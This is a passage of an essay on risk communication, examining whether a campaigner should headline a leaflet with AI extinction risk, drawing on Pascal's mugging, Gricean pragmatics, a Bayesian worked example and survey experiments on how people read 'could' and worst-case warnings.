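Calculations with enormous stakes have a bad reputation, partly because of a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name in 2007, and Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned it into a short dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic powers to reward him. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet's contents are worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal would lose one day and expect to gain about 100, and because he always maximises expected value, he hands over his wallet.

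An argument is clearly flawed if it lets a big enough promise outweigh any amount of doubt. Tiny probabilities of vast stakes would then dominate every decision, and whoever made the most extravagant claim would determine what we do.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues similarly criticise people like Ruth, comparing their case for prioritising extinction to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God however unlikely he is, because the alternative might be eternal damnation. They point out that an infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the wager shuts down debate about priorities.

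But Ruth's calculation uses a finite number of deaths, 8.2 billion, and a probability of 10 percent. The blog post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* compares this to going to the library because it gives out free ice cream one day a week and you have forgotten which day. Your chance of getting ice cream is one in seven, which is not infinitesimal. The post puts the chance of extinction in the next ten years at perhaps 1 percent, and says that this isn't a Pascalian number either, since about 1 percent of Americans are in prison or jail.

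Richards and colleagues disagree with Ruth mainly about the first premise. They think extinction by a rogue AI is "extremely unlikely", and they compare it to an asteroid strike, on which governments spend relatively little. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the chance of a collision with a planet-killing asteroid at between one in a million and one in ten million per century. If Ruth is right, extinction by AI is at least 100,000 times more likely than that. Whoever is right, the size of the stakes doesn't show that the probability is tiny.

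The post proposes one in a million as a cautious threshold, above which people needn't worry about Pascal's mugging. People generally admire airline pilots for regularly rehearsing engine failures, although fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash because an engine failed.

A one in a billion credence is on the other side of that line. If Ruth held it, she would expect about eight deaths among people now alive, and by ordinary cost-benefit analysis almost any other problem would deserve more of her worry. She could justify her leaflet only by counting future generations, because a billionth of Bostrom's ten million billion lives is still ten million. Her case would then depend entirely on the size of the future, much as the mugger's depends on the size of his promise. A one in a billion estimate is also very hard to check. One commenter on the post argued that tiny probabilities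 are acceptable when good evidence supports them, as it does for asteroids, and become Pascalian when they are more or less made up. Ruth's 10 percent is shaky too, but it would have to be 100,000 times too high for the right figure to be one in a million.

### Small effects bring the problem back

The case for trying to prevent a disaster may depend on the probability that you make a difference, rather than on the probability of the disaster itself. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger says he can make it land heads if you give him your wallet. The chance of hell is 50 percent, but you would be foolish to pay, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin. So Ruth can't answer the charge of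 Pascalian reasoning just by citing her 10 percent estimate.

Thornley thinks that people worried about AI can answer this objection, because the companies and governments involved are small enough for an ordinary person to have some influence on them. Others replied that the objection applies mainly to individuals. When the question is what the United States should do, its government could clearly change the risk a good deal.

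Small contributions can also add up. Suppose 10,000 people spend their careers on AI safety and together lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. On average, each lowers it by only one in a million, but that still saves 8,200 lives in expectation. If they had all dismissed such a small chance as a Pascal's mugging, none of that reduction would have happened. The Effective Altruism Forum post makes the same point about looking both ways before crossing a road. Looking once reduces the risk of being hit only slightly, so someone who dismissed that small risk at each crossing could justify never looking, and would have a good chance of being run over eventually.

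This reply works less well when nobody knows whether the small effects are good or bad. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* reworks Bostrom's dialogue so that the mugger wants Pascal's descendant to buy him a pint. Instead of claiming magical powers, he relies on the realistic thought that any everyday action has some minute chance of affecting the future of humanity. The effect of a single leaflet of Ruth's is similarly uncertain. It might cut the risk of extinction by one in ten billion, or it might raise it, for instance by making a sensible safety bill look hysterical. She can't estimate this for one leaflet, but she can ask whether the risk would be lower if campaigners in general led with extinction, which depends on how audiences respond.

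### From deserving weight to deserving the headline

A risk can deserve great weight in a decision without being the first thing people are told about. Hospital staff organise much of an operation around the small risk that the patient will die under anaesthetic. The letter to the patient may still begin with an instruction not to eat beforehand. The staff already take the risk seriously, and the patient can reduce it by fasting whether or not the letter mentions death.

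To get from her conclusion about decisions to one about headlines, Ruth needs three more premises:

6. Her audience gives extinction less weight than it deserves.
7. Reading about extinction first will lead them to do something that makes it less likely.
8. It won't draw them away from likelier harms so much that it does more damage than good.

The sixth depends on whom she is writing for. Some readers of AI safety forums think about little else, but the general public seems to have neglected the subject until recently, even though many people were worried about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that around 60 percent of people in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI. But when they surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change,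 mental health or unemployment.

The seventh premise is more doubtful. In October 2025 the same researchers tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person completed 15 rounds, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

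The method only ranks messages against each other, so the theme that came last could still have persuaded plenty of people. The researchers also didn't count how many petitions anyone signed. And a campaign sometimes needs only a few people, such as the 112 British lawmakers who backed ControlAI after briefings about extinction. Even so, the result is awkward for Ruth, because she argues that everything should be judged by its effect on the risk. If a headline about jobs would produce more support for the laws she wants, then by expected value she should write about jobs, even though she is trying to prevent extinction.

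### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

Critics of the extinction warnings most often attack the eighth premise. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* said people should stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, told a conference in November 2025 that AI was "already killing us today" by putting people out of work, spying on them, spreading false information and concentrating power. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) quotes her to support its view that these harms need governing immediately. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies to the *Nature* editorial by asking why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk.

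Richards and colleagues answer that prioritising existential risk may hamper work on known harms, because governments pass only so many laws a year, academics have limited time, and funders have to choose what to support. Regulations designed to prevent extinction may even get in the way of other regulations. For example, limits on releasing AI models openly might make sense to someone who fears an AI beyond human control, but they could make it harder to achieve transparency or prevent monopolies. Richards and colleagues don't think that prioritising known harms would hamper work on existential risk.

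Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this charge in three survey experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans, and nobody took part twice. They assigned people to read five news headlines with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

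Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings. Hoes and Gilardi corrected the p-values for the many hypotheses they tested, and a value below 0.05 is the usual standard for a real effect.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Corrected p-value |
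|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
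| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If headlines about existential risk distracted people from immediate harms, ratings for those harms should have fallen. Six of the seven ratings for immediate harms in the table rose, though mostly by too little to mean much. The seventh, perceived impact in the second study, fell by 0.42 points, which narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Critics can fairly cite this drop, but it didn't recur in the larger third study. Participants in that study also consistently rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

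So a reader who picks up Ruth's leaflet probably won't stop worrying about deepfakes or her job. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes further, taking the study to show that the common claim about distraction "simply is not true". That is too strong, because participants could rate every harm highly without having to choose between them. A minister with room for only one AI bill this year might worry equally about extinction and biased hiring software and still have to leave one out.

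*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, takes the study as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but regards the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention as an open question. That distinction is about right. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can leave documented harms less visible. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes herself claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The eighth premise therefore looks fairly safe for a public leaflet, but much less certain for a briefing to someone who controls a budget.

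### The reader's probability

Even if all the premises hold and Ruth is right to lead with extinction, her argument starts from a 10 percent chance, and her readers can apply it properly only if they have roughly that figure in mind. A reader who comes away thinking the chance is 60 percent will put the expected deaths at 4.9 billion instead of 820 million. That reader might then support measures that Ruth would consider excessive, such as a ban that delayed new medicines for decades.

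Ruth might reply that most people treat the risk as zero, so an exaggerated impression would at least make them behave more sensibly. That may be true of some readers, but the same argument would equally support printing "60 percent" on the leaflet, which would be a lie. Ruth can use expected value to show that extinction deserves her readers' attention, but she would need another argument to justify leaving them with a false idea of how likely it is.

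Readers also can't infer the probability of extinction from the headline alone. A campaigner who puts it at 2 percent and one who puts it at 28 percent could print identical leaflets, because the stakes are so large that the same expected-value calculation favours leading with extinction in both cases.

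## What can a listener reasonably infer from emphasis?

Ruth's headline, "AI could kill us all", literally claims very little, but most readers will take her to mean much more. The usual explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, whose *Logic and Conversation* (1975) treats conversation as a cooperative activity. Unless listeners have reason to think otherwise, they assume that a speaker believes what she says and has evidence for it, that it is relevant, and that she is giving about as much information as they need. When her words seem to fall short of this, they ask what else she must be thinking. Grice called the answer an implicature, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes as roughly what a hearer can work out from how someone said something, as opposed to what they said.

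In one of Grice's examples, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner. The passer-by hasn't said that the garage is open, but the remark would be pointless if he knew it was shut, so the driver can assume that he thinks it is open, or at least may be.

Another example is closer to Ruth's leaflet. Someone asks how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank and is told that he is doing quite well and hasn't been to prison yet. Few people who work in a bank have been to prison, so by mentioning it the speaker suggests that prison is a real possibility, perhaps because the friend is easily tempted or because his colleagues are crooks. Grice accepted that an implicature can be this open-ended when several explanations make equally good sense of the remark.

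### A bomb on the plane

If a pilot announced that there may be a bomb on the plane, the passengers would assume that the chance was big enough to matter and that the pilot had learned something, such as that someone had phoned in a threat. They would assume this even though the statement is strictly true of any flight.

The linguist Deniz Rudin argues in *Deriving a Variable-Strength Might* that "might" literally means only that the chance isn't zero. So someone can say without contradiction that an asteroid might wipe out all life tomorrow but the possibility is too remote to worry about. Listeners usually hear something stronger because tiny chances are seldom relevant to the conversation. They also assume the speaker has evidence, since a cooperative speaker wouldn't raise the possibility without any.

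How high a probability "might" conveys depends on the question. A party host who hears that Paul might come may buy more snacks, which only makes sense if there is a fair chance he will come. In another of Rudin's examples, a teacher asks which stocks have at least a 5 percent chance of rising today. A student who answers that Apple might rise conveys that its chance is at least 5 percent. Rudin expects "might" to suggest a lower probability when people care about very small probabilities, as physicists discussing particles do.

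A one in a thousand chance of a bomb would surely be ample reason to clear a plane. Passengers told to leave because of a possible bomb can therefore conclude that the danger is far greater than on an ordinary flight, but not that there is probably a bomb. Similarly, Ruth's readers can conclude that she has some reason for her warning and doesn't think the chance of extinction is trivial. To conclude that she expects extinction, they need a further assumption about why she put it in the headline.

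### Likely, or important even if unlikely

The passengers know why the pilot is talking to them, but someone reading Ruth's leaflet has to guess which question she is answering. If it is "What is going to happen with AI?", extinction belongs in the headline only if it is fairly likely, but if it is "What should we guard against?", extinction could belong there even at 1 percent. So her emphasis could mean that she thinks extinction is likely, or that she thinks it matters even if it's unlikely.

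Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Relevance*, argue that anyone who communicates is claiming another person's attention, and so implies that the information is relevant. This explains why emphasis conveys anything, but it doesn't settle which reading is right, since extinction would deserve attention on either. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, distinguish two things a speaker may care about, which are whether her words give listeners true beliefs and whether they lead listeners to act well. If Ruth's headline makes a reader support a sensible law while believing that she expects everyone to die, it has improved what he does but given him a false belief about her.

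British weather warnings have the same ambiguity. According to the Met Office's *Weather warnings guide*, many yellow warnings mean that moderate disruption is very likely, while others mean that much worse weather is possible but much less likely. Each warning comes with a grid of likelihood against impact, on which the forecasters tick the box that applies. But people have to look for the grid under "Further details", and *The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response* (2023) notes that the public typically gets the warnings without explicit information about either. Someone who sees only the colour can't tell which kind of yellow warning it is. Ruth's readers can't tell from her emphasis alone how likely she thinks extinction is, and she hasn't published a grid they could check.

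### A worked example

A remark can be informative without ruling anything out. Hartzell (2025) proposes measuring a remark's relevance by how much it shifts the probabilities of the possible answers to a question. Linguists also increasingly model Gricean reasoning with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. *Conversational Implicatures* (2025) calls this trend a "probabilistic turn". In these models, the listener considers how likely the speaker would be to choose those words under each belief she might hold.

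Suppose that Omar picks up Ruth's leaflet. Before reading it, he thinks that a campaigner like her might put the chance of extinction at 1 percent, 10 percent or 60 percent, and he gives these possibilities weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. His average guess is therefore 9.6 percent (0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 60). What he should think after seeing the headline depends on her policy, meaning when she would choose to lead with extinction:

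| Omar's view of Ruth's policy | His average guess after the headline |
|---|---|
| She would lead with extinction at any of the three credences | 9.6% |
| She would do so only at 10 percent or above | 22.5% |
| She would do so only if she thought it likely, which here means 60 percent | 60% |
| The first and third policies are equally probable | about 14% |

In the first row, Omar learns nothing about Ruth's credence, because she would have printed the same headline whatever her credence was. In the third row, he can infer that it is 60 percent.

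The last row takes a little more work. If Ruth's credence is 1 or 10 percent, there is a 50 percent chance that she has the policy that would produce this headline. If it is 60 percent, she would print it under either policy. Omar multiplies each weight by the chance of his seeing the headline:

- for 1 percent, 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- for 10 percent, 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15
- for 60 percent, 0.1 × 1 = 0.10

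These add up to 0.55. Dividing each by that total gives new weights of about 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18, and an average of about 14 percent.

The answer is below 35 percent, roughly the midpoint between 9.6 and 60, because the headline is also evidence about Ruth's policy. Many people would probably have guessed something nearer 35. By Omar's weights, a campaigner who stresses extinction only when she thinks it likely would print this leaflet one time in ten, while one who stresses it regardless of how likely she thinks it is would print it every time. After seeing it, he should be 91 percent sure that Ruth is the second kind. To end up at around a third, he would have to start out 90 percent sure that she stresses only what she thinks is likely.

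The weights are invented, and a reader who began by thinking that most campaigners put the probability at 60 percent would end with a much higher estimate. But the example shows that the critic must be nearly certain of Ruth's policy to infer "she expects it" from "she put it in the headline".

### Why "could" and not "will"?

So far Omar has considered whether Ruth would lead with extinction, but not how she would word it. If she put the chance at 60 percent, she could have written the stronger headline "AI will probably kill us all". Suppose half the campaigners who put the chance at 60 percent would have written that. The last of Omar's three products then falls from 0.10 to 0.05, and his average goes back to exactly 9.6 percent. If three-quarters would have, his average drops to about 7 percent, and the leaflet should lower his estimate of how likely Ruth thinks extinction is.

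Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, use a game to study how weak evidence for a claim can backfire. Five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, are hidden from a judge, who has to decide whether their average length is more than five inches. A contestant who gets a reward if the judge says "longer" may show him one stick, and picks one of six inches. Although this stick is longer than five inches, the judge can infer that the rest are probably short, because she would have shown a longer one if she had it. The inference only works if the judge expects her to show her best stick, and in the experiment only the participants who expected this made it.

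In *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) call listeners who reason this way "vigilant". When an investigator funded by a drug company reports that some patients improved, a vigilant listener notices that he didn't say "most". In their simulations, vigilant listeners got closer to the truth than credulous ones when the speaker was trying to persuade them, though they learned more slowly.

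However, politeness is a reason to read "could" the other way. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2005), in *Communicating Likelihood and Managing Face*, point out that people use words like "possibly" to soften criticism and impositions as well as to express doubt. Someone who says "you're possibly wrong here" may be quite sure that you are. People tend to soften bad news too, so a reader who takes Ruth's "could" for politeness will think she is more pessimistic than she is. I don't think a vigilant reader should give this much weight in her case, since a campaigner who wanted to spare people's feelings is unlikely to have chosen that headline. This reading is more plausible for a scientist talking cautiously to a minister.

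### How readers can tell which policy a speaker has

The genre of a statement often determines what a listener can infer from its emphasis. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires airlines to brief passengers on safety before each takeoff (FAA's *Passenger Safety Information Briefing and Briefing Cards* (2024)). Passengers rightly infer nothing about their own flight from hearing about emergency exits and seat belts, because the crew would say the same thing whatever the risk. That risk is very low: IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or about one in 4.8 million. But if a flight attendant repeated the brace position halfway across the Atlantic, passengers would infer that something was wrong, since that isn't part of the routine.

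An insurance brochure with a burning house on the cover is like the safety card, in that nobody thinks the insurer is predicting a fire. But forecasters are supposed to describe what will happen, so viewers assume that a presenter who opens with snow expects it. Campaign posters fall in between. Readers know that a poster is meant to win support, and many campaigns aim to prevent things that probably won't happen to the reader. But many others, such as those against a hospital closure, are about things that will happen unless somebody stops them.

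A listener can reasonably infer different things from the same words depending on the context. "AI could kill us all" looks like a reason to act when it appears on a leaflet with a petition on the back, but much more like a prediction when it is the title of a talk in a series on what the next twenty years will bring.

The speaker's job matters for similar reasons. A fire officer visiting a school will talk about fires even if the risk there is low, and someone whose job is to reduce the risk of extinction will probably talk about extinction. If Ruth works for such a group and the leaflet names it, readers have less reason to think she expects extinction. If she is a retired headteacher who has never campaigned for anything and paid for the printing herself, they can reasonably infer more, because most people in her position who put the chance at 1 percent would not have gone to the trouble.

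Readers can also ask whether the stakes alone would explain the emphasis. The stakes are too low to explain a leaflet headlined "AI could make your emails duller", so its author presumably thinks that this is likely. Everyone dying is serious enough to explain a headline by itself, which favours Ruth. But the stakes don't explain why she chose AI, since an asteroid that killed everyone would be just as bad and she hasn't printed a leaflet about asteroids. A reader can fairly conclude that she thinks AI is more likely to kill everyone, or at least that people can do more about it. Because the chance of a planet-killing asteroid is so small, she could believe either and still put the chance of extinction from AI far below 10 percent.

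### What a number adds

Ruth can spare her readers this guesswork by writing "I put the chance at 10 percent" under the headline. If Omar believes she is reporting her view honestly, he will guess that her estimate is 10 percent, whatever her policy is. Grice called this cancelling an implicature, which means adding something that blocks an inference without contradicting what the speaker said.

A verbal qualification narrows the range of estimates a speaker might hold, but may not tell the listener which one is right. If Ruth adds "though it probably won't", Omar can rule out 60 percent, but he still doesn't know whether her estimate is 1 or 10 percent. If he keeps the relative weights he gave those two, his average falls to 4 percent, so he now underestimates how worried she is.

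Words can show what a speaker wants people to focus on better than a bare number can. Bonnefon and Villejoubert describe work by the psychologists Teigen and Brun on this property, called directionality. "There is a small chance of rain" and "rain is unlikely" could both express the same probability, but the first draws attention to the rain and the second to its absence. Someone who hears the first is more likely to think of reasons why it might rain, and to consider taking an umbrella. "10 percent" on its own could be followed by "so we must act" or "so there's no need to panic". Ruth gives a number for how likely she thinks extinction is, and her headline makes clear which of these she means.

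Other choices of wording matter too. "I am 10 percent confident that AI will kill us" presents the figure as Ruth's own opinion, while "there is a 10 percent chance" sounds more like a measured fact about the world. Calling the chance a "risk" marks the outcome as bad, which is already obvious for extinction, but it also makes the figure sound like grounds for concern.

### Trust, fear and repetition

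Omar's calculations estimate Ruth's credence, not his own. Learning that she is at 10 percent may move him close to 10 percent if he thinks she knows a lot about AI, but if he thinks she is a crank, he may understand her perfectly and still believe the chance is zero. The model also assumes that he reasons calmly about her motives, whereas a reader picturing his children's deaths may never ask what else she could have written.

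It also treats the leaflet as the only one he sees. Suppose that five campaigners send him the same headline, and that he starts from the same weights as before and assumes all five share one credence. If he thinks each chose a policy independently, with even odds between leading with extinction at any credence and doing so only when it is likely, his average should rise to about 48 percent, because it is unlikely that all five would stress an unlikely disaster. But campaigners in the same movement tend to have read the same expected-value arguments and drawn the same conclusion about headlines. If all five share a policy, the other four leaflets add no evidence, and he should stay at 14 percent.

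## What do experiments and polls show about how people hear worst cases?

Omar worked out what Ruth probably believes by asking when a campaigner like her would print that headline, but most readers give a leaflet only a few seconds. Psychologists have tested how people understand words like "could" when nobody prompts them to think about the speaker's motives. The results are mostly awkward for Ruth, though nearly all of these experiments are about batteries, jeans, rain or sea levels rather than AI.

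### What people hear in "can" and "could"

Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, showed people how much a product's performance varied and asked them to write natural sentences about it using "can" or "will". When laptop batteries lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, people wrote that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but *can* last 3.5, often adding "up to". They did the same for good and bad outcomes. In a further experiment, people who read such sentences took "can" to suggest something fairly probable. So speakers choose the figure because it is the maximum, which few batteries reach, but listeners expect a battery to last about that long.

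Ruth's headline says "could", but this makes little difference. Teigen, Filkuková and Hohle (2018), in *It can become 5 °C warmer*, ran five experiments on climate forecasts. People used "can", "could", "may" and "possible" for the highest values on a graph, however improbable, and still believed those values had a substantial chance of happening. The pattern was the same for all four words, in both English and Norwegian.

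Juanchich and Sirota, in *How much will the sea level rise?*, measured the size of the gap. Their participants saw a chart of projections for the year 2100, ranging from 10 to 18 inches. The middle value, 14 inches, came up in 40 percent of the projections, and the values at either end in 10 percent each. People completed a sentence such as "It is possible that the sea will rise ... inches" and then rated the chance of the rise they had chosen. Three experiments, with 93, 98 and 88 American participants, covered one phrase each. The table gives the results for the roughly one-third of participants in each who saw the phrase without any numbers attached:

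| Phrase in the sentence | Chose a value at or beyond either end of the chart | How often the chosen value came up in the projections (average) | Chance people gave it (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "unlikely" | 90% | 5% | 25% |
| "possible" | 47% | 25% | 58% |
| "virtually certain" | 20% | 32% | 67% |

In a fourth experiment, with 89 psychology students, 64 percent of those given "possible" on its own chose an extreme value. On average, the chosen values appeared in 16 percent of the projections, but the students gave them a 49 percent chance.

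The most striking result is in the top row, where many people completed the "unlikely" sentence with a rise larger than any in the chart, then gave it a chance of about one in four. Some of the gap in the other rows may come from people reading "14 inches" as "at least 14 inches", which makes the event more probable, but that can't explain the gap for values that never came up.

Juanchich and Sirota found that belief in climate change didn't predict whether someone chose an extreme value. But in the experiment with "possible", people who believed in it more firmly overestimated the chance of their chosen value by more. Among Ruth's readers, those who already worry about AI might therefore misread her the most.

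In these experiments, the same people chose the figures and rated them, and they had seen the chart, so they weren't ordinary listeners. An ordinary listener hears only the sentence, and "possible" by itself typically suggests about a 50 percent chance. If Ruth's readers understood "could" the same way, they would think she meant a probability roughly five times her actual estimate.

### Reasons to doubt that the effect is so large

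*People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) found that earlier experiments had partly created the preference for extremes by choosing the probability words for people. In the first of its eight experiments, 114 British residents filled in both the probability word and the figure. The researchers discarded about a quarter of the sentences because they made no sense. In the rest, people mostly described the most common outcome and called it "likely" or "expected", and only 15 percent of the sentences mentioned an extreme.

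This makes Ruth's choice of words more informative than the earlier work implied. When unprompted, people tend to talk about what will probably happen, so listeners have some reason to assume a speaker is doing that. A campaigner who talks about the worst case is departing from that habit, and readers can't tell this from the word "could".

But people overestimated the probability of even ordinary outcomes. In that first experiment, they gave their chosen figure a 64 percent chance, when it had come up about 30 percent of the time. In another experiment, 225 people predicted a range of battery lives, rated its probability, and then estimated how many of the 145 batteries had fallen within it. Those who chose only the most common interval got the count almost exactly right, but their probabilities were 38 percentage points too high, so misreading the chart can't be the whole explanation.

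So people can know how often something happens and still give a much higher number when asked for its probability. Some may be using percentages to say "this is the best guess" rather than to report a frequency. This affects every study in which people rate the chance of an AI disaster, because a reader who answers "50 percent" may not expect disaster in half of all possible futures.

Extinction also differs from sea level in that it either happens or doesn't, whereas any sea level a speaker mentions is one point in a range. But extinction is also the far end of the scale of how badly AI could turn out. Readers know that humanity has never died out, while they know nothing comparable about an invented brand of laptop. Both facts probably keep most readers' estimates of the risk well below 50 percent.

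Juanchich and colleagues also found a possible reason why worst cases get into headlines. They asked 93 people to rank three true statements about a product, giving its minimum, average and maximum. People found the maximum the most interesting. No statement was a clear favourite for usefulness, though the average did slightly better overall. An editor would see the appeal of Ruth's headline over "AI will probably cause a good deal of trouble", even if readers would learn as much from the second.

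### The same word for a worse outcome

The severity effect also raises readers' estimates, because people take the same probability word to mean a higher chance when the outcome is worse. In a well-known study by Adam Harris and Adam Corner (2011), participants read that experts considered a large rise in sea level "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". Some were told that the rise would make an island disappear, and others that high cliffs protected the island. Participants took the phrase to mean a higher probability when the island was at risk. Other researchers have since found the effect with medical and forensic examples, and with percentages as well as words.

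A common explanation is that underestimating a severe risk does more harm than overestimating it. Someone who underestimates a flood may lose her house, while someone who overestimates it loses an afternoon carrying furniture upstairs. It can make sense to lean towards overestimating, particularly when the probability is uncertain. Few risks would be worse to underestimate than extinction, so the same habit would lead readers to infer a higher probability from "AI could kill us all" than from "AI could make your writing worse".

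Speakers also seem to rate an outcome as more likely when it is severe. British psychologists and four Southeast Asian weather agencies tested forecasters using a grid of likelihood against impact, much like the one behind the Met Office's warnings. They told each forecaster how likely an effect of heavy rain was, for instance 10 to 30 percent, and asked which cell of the grid to tick. Forecasters could show how bad the effect was by choosing a column, so they had no need to inflate the likelihood. In the main study, with 213 participants, they still tended to tick a higher likelihood for severe effects than for minor ones of equal probability.

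The result was clear in Indonesia and Vietnam but not statistically detectable in Malaysia and the Philippines, perhaps because participants in the latter two countries weren't working in their first language. When the researchers offered forecasters the choice openly, only 17 to 32 percent, depending on the country, preferred to raise the likelihood for a more severe effect.

The forecasters then translated finished warnings back into numbers, and gave higher numbers when the impact was severe. They didn't discount for the exaggeration they had just made. If ordinary conversation works the same way, a frightening forecast could be exaggerated twice, once when the speaker picks a word and again when the listener interprets it. Ruth can guard against the first by choosing her words carefully, but she has less control over the second.

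Politeness can instead lead people to understate a danger. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, notes that a doctor may call a tumour "possibly" malignant when she thinks it probably is, though the same word on a poster can overstate a danger. Official vocabularies don't always help. Teigen points out that the UN's climate panel defines "likely" and "unlikely" as ranges of probability, but repeatedly uses "can" and "could" in its reports without defining them.

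People who think a risk is high aren't necessarily put off by it. Filkuková and Teigen (2012), in *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*, asked people about cosmetics and drugs. Participants thought that side effects that "can" happen were more frequent than the intended benefits. Yet they found such warnings less discouraging than the corresponding statistics. Perhaps readers have seen "can cause drowsiness" on so many packets that they no longer take much notice. Someone reading Ruth's leaflet might similarly think she means 40 percent, yet worry less than if it had said "one in ten".

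### Knowing the odds and ignoring them

Readers may also understand the probability correctly but ignore it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this probability neglect. When an outcome arouses strong feelings, people react to how bad it is and give little weight to how likely it is. Juanchich and colleagues mention this as one reason rare extremes, such as the risk of dying, get more attention than ordinary results.

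Sunstein relied partly on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001), who asked students what they would pay to avoid either a painful electric shock or the loss of $20. The typical offer to avoid losing the money rose from $1 when the chance of loss was 1 percent to $18 when it was 99 percent. For the shock, the offer rose only from $7 to $10 across the same probabilities, which suggests that the students more or less ignored how likely the shock was.

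Neglecting probability is a different problem from the severity effect, which gives readers a mistaken idea of how likely Ruth thinks extinction is. A reader who neglects probability may understand that she means 10 percent, but would have reacted the same way to 1 percent or 60. Ruth hasn't given that reader a false belief, but she stressed extinction because of an expected-value argument, which depends on the probability he is ignoring.

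Many people may not feel about human extinction as they do about an electric shock, because extinction is abstract and has never happened, while almost everyone can imagine a shock. Trippenbach and colleagues found that existential risk did worse than any other theme in their test of messages about AI, which would be surprising if the subject overwhelmed people with dread. Probability neglect seems more plausible for a vivid message, such as a film of a particular family dying, than for a line of text on a leaflet.

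### A worst case with and without its context

In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (2019), Lauren Howe, Jon Krosnick and colleagues tested how worst cases affect trust. They gave a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults a prediction about sea levels over the next hundred years. One group read only the most likely figure, for example a rise of about 4 feet. A second group also read a worst case, and a third read a worst case of 7 feet and a best case of 1 foot.

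According to Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm*, 7.9 percentage points more people reported high trust in scientists after reading the best and worst cases than after reading only the most likely figure. People who read both cases also accepted the message more readily. Adding only the worst case didn't have the same effect.

Half the participants then read another sentence saying that storm surges could unpredictably worsen the effects of rising seas. This erased the gain, and the share with high trust was 4.9 points lower among people who read it than among those who had seen only the most likely figure. Education and party made no difference to these results. Howe suggests scientists could highlight uncertainty that has predictable limits, without overwhelming people with factors nobody can quantify.

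Ruth's headline is like Howe's worst case by itself, but with even less context, because Howe's participants always had the most likely figure to compare it with. The closest match to Howe's best version would be a leaflet that says what Ruth thinks will probably happen, how well AI could turn out and how badly. On Howe's evidence, that might win her more trust. It would also make the extinction claim harder to mistake for a prediction.

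She would still have to deal with the equivalent of the storm surge. Scientists can put rough limits on sea-level rise, but much of the uncertainty about AI comes from having no precedent, and an honest leaflet would probably say so. The experiment suggests that admitting this would reduce trust in her and acceptance of her message. But it didn't measure what participants thought the chance of a 7-foot rise was, and whether people trust a speaker doesn't show whether they understood her.

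Trust doesn't always suffer when officials stress a danger that may not exist. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a research review, describes a Canadian study about an invented micro-organism in tap water, with no consensus on its dangers. Participants trusted the government marginally more when it presented the organism as a potential risk and recommended precautions, without telling them to expect an epidemic. Much like that message, Ruth's leaflet pairs a warning on the front with a petition on the back.

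### An evening at Harvard

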